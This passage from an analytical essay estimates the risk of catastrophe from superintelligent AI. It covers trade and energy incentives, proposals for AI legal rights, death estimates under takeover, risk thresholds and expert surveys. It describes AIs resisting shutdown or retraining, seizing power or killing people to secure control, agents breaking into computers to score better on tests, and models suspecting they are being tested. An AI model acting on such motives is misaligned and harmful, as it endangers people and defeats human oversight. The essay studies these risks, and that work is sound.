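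Even if an AI prefers trade, its reason to spare people depends largely on which resource it is short of. If it is short of specialised chips, it can trade food and energy, which it has to spare, for human labour that saves computing time. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what there is. A human body uses about 100 watts continuously, so a day's work takes at least 2.4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy used to grow food. An AI that could do the same work with 1 kilowatt-hour, and had a use for the rest, would do better without the worker. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and so end its shortage. That would help only if its demand for energy grew more slowly than the supply.

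The economist Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people will keep well-paid jobs. But in a passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he similarly concedes that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting or taxing AI's use of resources. That expectation is sensible while governments are in charge, but not if they can't overrule the AI.

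### Legal rights for AI

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have protective guarantees, but gives no extra security to people without them. Salib and Goldstein want the law to help provide such guarantees while AIs are still weak enough to need people's cooperation.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game with the following illustrative payoffs.

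| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against a hostile one it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

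Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. But an AI with these rights could invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own projects, then make a similar deal the next month. Each deal in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine them for breaking the law. An AI that expects its owner to switch it off anyway has much less reason to fear punishment.

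The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less to them than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and a successful surprise attack is always better. Trade is better than such an attack only if the reduction is below 0.06 per cent per deal. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but an AI that expected people to replace it within a year might well value later deals much less than early ones. Fear can also prevent trade, since attacking remains the best response for a side that expects an attack.

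There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither Hindus nor Israelis could replace the other side with machines, and the parties in both cases are far more alike than people and superintelligent AI.

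In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. The article also proposes rules to slow AIs' rise. AIs would need human oversight to improve themselves, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

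Bargaining works best when each side can still hurt the other. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. Now suppose the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent. It can expect about 98.9 per cent from fighting, so it has no reason to accept a division that leaves people more than about 1.1 per cent. That might be plenty to live on, but the AI could demand a new division whenever it had grown stronger. People might improve their position with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked, since this would hurt the AI more than it hurt them.

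Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI would have no incentive to cooperate if it could easily defeat people and had no use for their work. Legal rights might give a moderately powerful AI a reason not to fight, and so prevent or delay a takeover. They might also help it become powerful enough to stop cooperating, although Salib and Goldstein think the benefit is likely to be larger than this risk. Once an AI has decisive power, people can't enforce a legal agreement against it.

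### Whether sparing people would be cheap

An AI with no use for people might still let them live if the cost was small enough. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth intercepts a fraction R²/(4d²) of the Sun's light, where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. This is about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy.

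The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks even a very faint wish to keep people alive would be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. He was replying to an essay by Nate Soares, MIRI's president (Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*). Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, since building as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would have no wish at all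 to keep people alive.

Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth corresponds to about $77 of his fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight from an AI either. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much if he could get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, an AI could probably use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it wanted than people could offer in return.

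Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people merely because doing so would take few of its resources. This refutes the view that people would be safe just because the solar system is large. But Christiano claims that when sparing people takes so little, a motive too weak to affect anything else could be enough. An AI with only faint goodwill toward people might rarely find them enough of an obstacle to override it.

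An AI with such goodwill would spare people if it were willing to give up a larger share of its resources than keeping them alive requires. If that takes a billionth, an AI willing to give up a millionth cares a thousand times as much as it needs to. But suppose two AIs are racing to control the solar system, and the month's delay from sparing people would lose either of them a tenth of what it could otherwise win. The same goodwill is then 100,000 times too small. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Rival AIs, which LeCun counts on for protection, could therefore make people less safe if none of them was on humanity's side.

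Soares thinks even a tiny w is hard to achieve, because making an AI care slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but that might not save the people who exist. Someone who preserves a forest may still reshape it to suit their own taste, and an AI might likewise prefer an improved substitute for humanity. This is a serious objection to relying on accidental goodwill. Still, developers train AI on an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so some lasting concern for actual people seems more likely than it would be in a mind with randomly chosen goals. But training might also produce a slight dislike of people, which, as Christiano notes, could have just as large an effect.

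### People as fuel, obstacles and rivals

Soares also gives reasons why an AI indifferent to people would want to get rid of them. It could burn living things for energy, or use up the sunlight they need. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. If so, burning everything alive on Earth would yield about as much energy as collecting ten days of sunlight, and the AI could do it only once. An AI with no motive to refuse this small gain would presumably still take it.

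The danger of competition may matter more, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might be a real threat to the first. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them forever, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from people to less than one in a billion while using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant adds that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

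Whether a far more powerful AI would have reason to spare people depends on how far ahead it is. An AI that could only just defeat people might kill a great many of them to secure its victory, or threaten to do so and carry out the threat. One with an overwhelming lead could easily take away their chips and laboratories instead. People might therefore be in more danger during a takeover by an AI with a narrow lead. A wider gap makes people less dangerous to the AI, but probably also less useful to it.

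### Takeover and killing everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates whether AIs take over from how many people they kill. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade with people. He guesses that if this happens, about half of the people then alive will die on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone will.

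Greenblatt reaches these figures by considering three causes of death. He gives a 15 per cent chance that AIs would cause extinction as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. He adds about 4 per cent for AIs that actively want people dead, and about 5 per cent for extinction during or soon after the takeover because killing people helps the AIs win or keep power. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

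The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how likely AIs are to have a slight motive to spare people. Greenblatt puts this at about 85 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it saves people is about 70 per cent. Some of the motives he includes are very speculative, such as payment from alien civilisations that would like humanity to survive. A commenter who shared many of his intuitions couldn't go above 10 to 15 per cent for the chance that AIs would care even slightly. Using that figure in the same calculation, a slight motive would save people only about one time in ten.

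Other forecasts differ even more. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says people "tend to die as a side effect" when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated starting probabilities from sets of comparable past events and found AI control over the world far more likely than human extinction. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and it has the same problem as estimates based on the fate of other species, in that comparable cases are hard to choose.

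Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, accepts parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so AIs could hardly kill them passively through industrial growth unless they first disempowered everyone almost instantly. An average can hide this difference. If there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies and otherwise everyone survives, the expected share of deaths is the same as if half of humanity were certain to die, but only in the first case might nobody be left to rebuild.

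### Survival without control

Extinction and mass death both count as catastrophes. The arguments that people would be useful to an AI and that sparing them would take few resources, if sound, lower the chance that an AI with decisive power would kill everyone. They also lower the chance that it would kill billions, but by less, because people might die in the fighting before the AI could safely spare them. Greenblatt also notes that an AI might destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter, since that would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

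The third outcome is that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. They might live comfortably, like many horses whose owners simply enjoy having them around, and even run their own towns and schools for as long as the AI allowed it. This would still be a catastrophe because people could never again decide anything important that the AI opposed, though some people would consider such a life acceptable, particularly if the AI never interfered. In Conitzer's example, even obedient humans who want only to serve their ants make decisions that the ants can't correct.

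The arguments for sparing people do little to show that an AI would leave them in control. Providing food, air and some sunlight for eight billion people might take a billionth of an AI's resources. Letting them have real control would mean giving up far more, because they could then switch the AI off or forbid it to build its solar collectors. An AI that would give up a millionth of what it wants in order to keep people alive would therefore have no reason to hand power back to them. Trade wouldn't restore their control either, since even a well-paid worker can't overrule the employer.

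So the chance that an indifferent AI with decisive power would cause a catastrophe depends a great deal on whether permanently losing control counts as a catastrophe even if people survive. The 20 per cent in the earlier illustration might be reasonable if only extinction counts, but it is too low if permanent loss of control also counts, unless the AI would probably leave its power unused. Raising it to 90 per cent more than triples the total risk, even for the person in that illustration who thought protective goals were by far the most likely, and even if the AI never kills anyone.

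## What makes a risk non-negligible

People who call a risk non-negligible may mean that it is above zero, that nobody can rule it out, or that it is large enough to act on. The gap argument succeeds only if the risk is large enough to act on, which is much harder to show than either of the others.

Nearly every risk is above zero, but some are small enough to ignore, such as the risk that a meteorite will hit a particular house tonight. A risk that we can't rule out may actually be zero. For instance, superintelligence poses no risk if it is physically impossible, but nobody can be sure today whether it is. So someone who says that we can't rule out a catastrophe hasn't said how likely it is, and people need at least a rough idea of that to decide what to do.

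### Thresholds for action

One way to set a threshold is to multiply a loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. With eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 2,000 chance amounts to four million. On this approach, a precaution is worth taking if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution in the same units as the loss. A government that would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death should therefore pay up to $4 trillion to remove a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction. But it should pay nothing for a programme that leaves the risk unchanged, however large the risk is.

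Safety regulators often set fixed limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its limits for nuclear power stations and later extended them to other industries. It regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between those limits as far as is reasonably practicable. The American nuclear regulator wants the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the world's 400 or so power reactors were all at that limit, such damage would happen about once every 25 years. In aviation, American and European regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of at most about 1 in a billion per flight hour. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a failure at that limit would destroy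 one about every 20 years.

An AI that killed everyone would kill each individual, so we can judge the risk of extinction by limits on individual risk. British standards treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Over the 74 years to 2100, those annual risks add up to about 1 in 136 and 1 in 13,500. By these standards, a risk of extinction by 2100 would be intolerable above roughly 0.7 per cent and broadly acceptable below roughly 0.007 per cent.

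These limits may be too lax for extinction, because they ignore how many people die at once. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the Health and Safety Executive treats a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable. If that limit fell proportionally as the number of deaths rose, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths. Nobody could show that a new technology met it. Even asteroids would exceed it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large impact.

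### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are high enough, multiplying them by their probability can justify almost any action. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fortune the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then promises him more than a quadrillion times the value of the wallet, so by expected value Pascal ought to hand it over. Some critics think the case for worrying about AI works the same way, with stakes so high that no probability is low enough to ignore.

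A possible remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. He thought a healthy man of 56 had this chance of dying in the next 24 hours and didn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower. It is hard to find a principled reason for choosing either.

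Any such threshold also makes decisions depend on how people divide up the risks. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in a million, and a laboratory plans 10,000 experiments, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster. The government would ignore the risk from each experiment, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent. Similarly, someone could divide "AI kills everyone" into thousands of detailed scenarios and dismiss them one at a time. The government could add up related risks before applying the threshold, but it would then need a rule for which risks are related.

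*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. It answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A 1 in 2,000 risk would pass even Buffon's threshold. This answer works well for people who count only those alive today, but less well for people who also count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, lowering its probability by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and the argument starts to resemble the mugger's. The answer also assumes that the claimed probabilities have some basis.

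### When a reassuring argument is wrong

The best argument that some risk remains comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, and it begins with a reassuring estimate. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of catastrophe from an AI at one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the reassuring argument is sound". Then

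P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If we are 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and think there would be a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it isn't, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. If the analysis had put the risk at one in a trillion, the total would be almost the same.

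Serious errors are common enough to make that 1 per cent plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who know that a wrong dose can kill, make dosing errors about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its background theory may be wrong, its model of the particular case may leave something out, or its calculation may contain a mistake. An argument for an AI's safety could have correct arithmetic but rest on a wrong theory, for instance one that assumes a system that behaves well in tests will behave well once it has real power. If the theory has a 95 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 99 per cent and the calculation 99.9 per cent, the argument has only a 94 per cent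 chance of being sound. If the risk of catastrophe when the argument fails is still 5 per cent, the total risk rises to about 1 in 330.

One objection is that the total risk comes almost entirely from the assumed 5 per cent. Replacing it with 0.1 per cent in the original example lowers the total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 91,000, and replacing it with one in a million leaves the total at one in a million. Someone could also make any imaginable disaster look alarming by assuming a 5 per cent risk of it.

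The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shows why the same figure doesn't suit every case. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a figure is vastly greater than the figure itself. Even if that reasoning failed, though, it wouldn't follow that the collider had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays give a separate reason for confidence, because they have struck the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying them.

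Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. If the reassuring argument about an AI failed, people would face a system that might gain decisive power and might not have goals that protect them. The illustrative calculations for an AI with unknown goals gave risks of about 0.3 and 3 per cent, even after allowing for the chance that no large gap or decisive power appears. A reassuring argument therefore can't reduce the risk to almost nothing unless people are nearly certain that it is sound or have another reason to feel safe that would hold even if it failed. This doesn't establish the 5 per cent figure.

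A second argument can provide such a reason. If two arguments each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, both will fail only one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 167,000. But if both assume that the AI behaves the same way when nobody is watching, both could fail if that assumption is false.

The formula also moderates extreme pessimism, as Ord and colleagues note. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI doom ranging from Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent to LeCun's less than 0.01 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of an argument for 99.9 per cent, and would put the risk at 5 per cent if that argument failed, should estimate it at about 90 per cent overall. With the same 5 per cent fallback, someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument for 0.01 per cent should estimate it at about 0.06 per cent.

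### Multiplying premises together

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide an argument into premises, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith used this method in 2021 to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
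| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive versions that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

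In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Faster progress in AI can't account for the whole change. Even if people were certain to be able to build such systems and have strong incentives to do so, the other four probabilities would multiply to only 9.9 per cent. He must therefore also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

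The estimate is also unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He suspected that his friends and colleagues had influenced him, since most of them already worried about AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. If someone hesitates to give any premise more than 90 per cent, an argument with 20 premises can't get above about 12 per cent, even if every premise is almost certainly true. People may also rate later premises too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, for example, earlier attempts to control them have failed, which makes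 further failure more likely. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives 4.6 per cent. He admitted that this wasn't much of a test, because he was already used to thinking about the original six.

Overlooking other routes to the same outcome also makes a risk look too small. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to gain power for themselves. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. But adding up the chances of many routes can overstate the risk, because if the routes overlap, the same danger is counted twice. A short argument isn't necessarily better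 than a long one, since a single premise such as "AI takes over" may combine a dozen things that all have to happen.

### What experts and forecasters say

Surveys show what informed people think the risk is, though they have asked different groups about different outcomes.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
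| Same panel, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | Same | 2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Same | 0.38% |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the newest expert forecasts. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. These roughly correspond to a world with an intelligence gap and a world without one, and the median expert thinks catastrophe is five times as likely in the first. But speed may explain part of the difference, since both optimists and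 pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The forecasts also cover only mass death, so they leave out a future in which people survive comfortably under an AI's control.

The panel included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. Such an event would be much smaller than a catastrophe.

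*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people attending a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the risk ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a mean of 34. People who attend such a summit usually think the danger is serious already, so the survey mostly shows how much concerned people disagree. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so a high estimate doesn't mean that the respondent expects everyone to die.

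The survey of AI researchers has a broader sample. Respondents estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, over three times the median, because some respondents gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust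 its methods are because of misunderstandings.

The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers put a slightly adapted version of the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. The difference is striking even allowing for the adapted question and an audience that had chosen to attend.

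Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds little evidence because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so treating them as 241 extra experts would largely count the same human opinions again. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations.

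The tournament in the table ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and included 169 superforecasters and experts on the risks concerned. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The experts weren't a neutral sample, since 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

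*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, even though the participants could win money by persuading each other. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong.

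The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt by the organisers, in spring 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. After eight weeks, the two groups still disagreed widely. The median estimate of the probability that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100 was 1 per cent among the sceptics and 32 per cent among the concerned participants.

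Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. But people who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so we can't use their record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. A forecaster can also misjudge how fast AI improves without misjudging what goals it will have.

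How a survey asks for a probability can matter more than who answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. By the British limits, 2 per cent would be intolerable and 1 in 30 million broadly acceptable. Experts who have thought about the subject for years would probably change their answers much less, but nobody knows how much less.

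### Unreliable estimates and false alarms

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate probabilities from past frequencies, but there is no suitable class of past events for AI takeover. Astronomers can use the well-tested physics of asteroid orbits, but there is no comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how good forecasters are at judging rare catastrophes, least of all human extinction, for which there will never be a record. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.01 per cent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 37 per cent by the first forecaster's estimates and 99 per cent by the second's. If none did happen, that would only modestly favour the second forecaster.

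The unreliability of risk estimates is a strong reason not to rely on precise figures. A government shouldn't choose a policy that makes sense at a risk of 10 per cent but not at 2 per cent just because a panel's median estimate was 10. Unreliability is a weaker reason to do nothing, because the estimates can be too low as well as too high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. When people have to make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use whatever rough judgements they have.

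However, acting on a false alarm can also lead to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, and a pause would delay it by one year. Counting only people now alive, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. A pause that moved development to a less careful country might not lower that probability at all. Carlsmith mentions a real overreaction, in which countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents at power stations, plausibly doing more harm than good.

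Warnings about AI may also do harm. If they convince governments that superintelligence brings decisive power, governments may rush to build it first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that such a race could lead to war and weaken safety rules, making it more likely that people lose control of AI.

Critics also worry that distant dangers distract people from present issues such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Swoboda and colleagues examined several versions of this complaint, including the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. Investment did rise sharply, but they found no evidence that this talk was the cause, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. More investment could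 also fund work on both kinds of harm. But officials have limited time, so a false alarm could use up their attention even if it didn't reduce anyone's budget.

Some precautions are much more burdensome than others, so no single probability threshold suits them all. Testing models before release and reporting accidents impose little burden and would help against ordinary failures too, so even a small risk of catastrophe could justify them. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need much stronger evidence, both that the risk is high and that the ban would reduce it.

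In a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar called the evidence on misaligned, power-seeking AI concerning but inconclusive. She concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. She found clear cases of systems exploiting badly stated goals, and strong theoretical reasons to expect some systems to seek power, but no public examples of misaligned AI doing so. Since then, agents have broken into other people's computers to do better on a test. This makes the concern less speculative, though such break-ins are still far from an attempt to take control of society.

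A very high or very low estimate of the risk requires a lot of confidence about the gap argument's four factors, which are the gap, the power it brings, goals that give people no protection, and the harm that follows. To be 95 per cent sure of catastrophe by this route, someone would have to give the four factors an average probability of almost 99 per cent. The British level for a broadly acceptable risk is about 1 in 13,500 by 2100. To put the risk below that level while keeping the earlier illustrative figures of 0.8 for the gap and 0.5 each for power and harm, someone would have to be about 99.96 per cent sure that the AI's goals would protect people. Tests of present models can't support that much confidence, particularly since the models often suspect that they are being tested.
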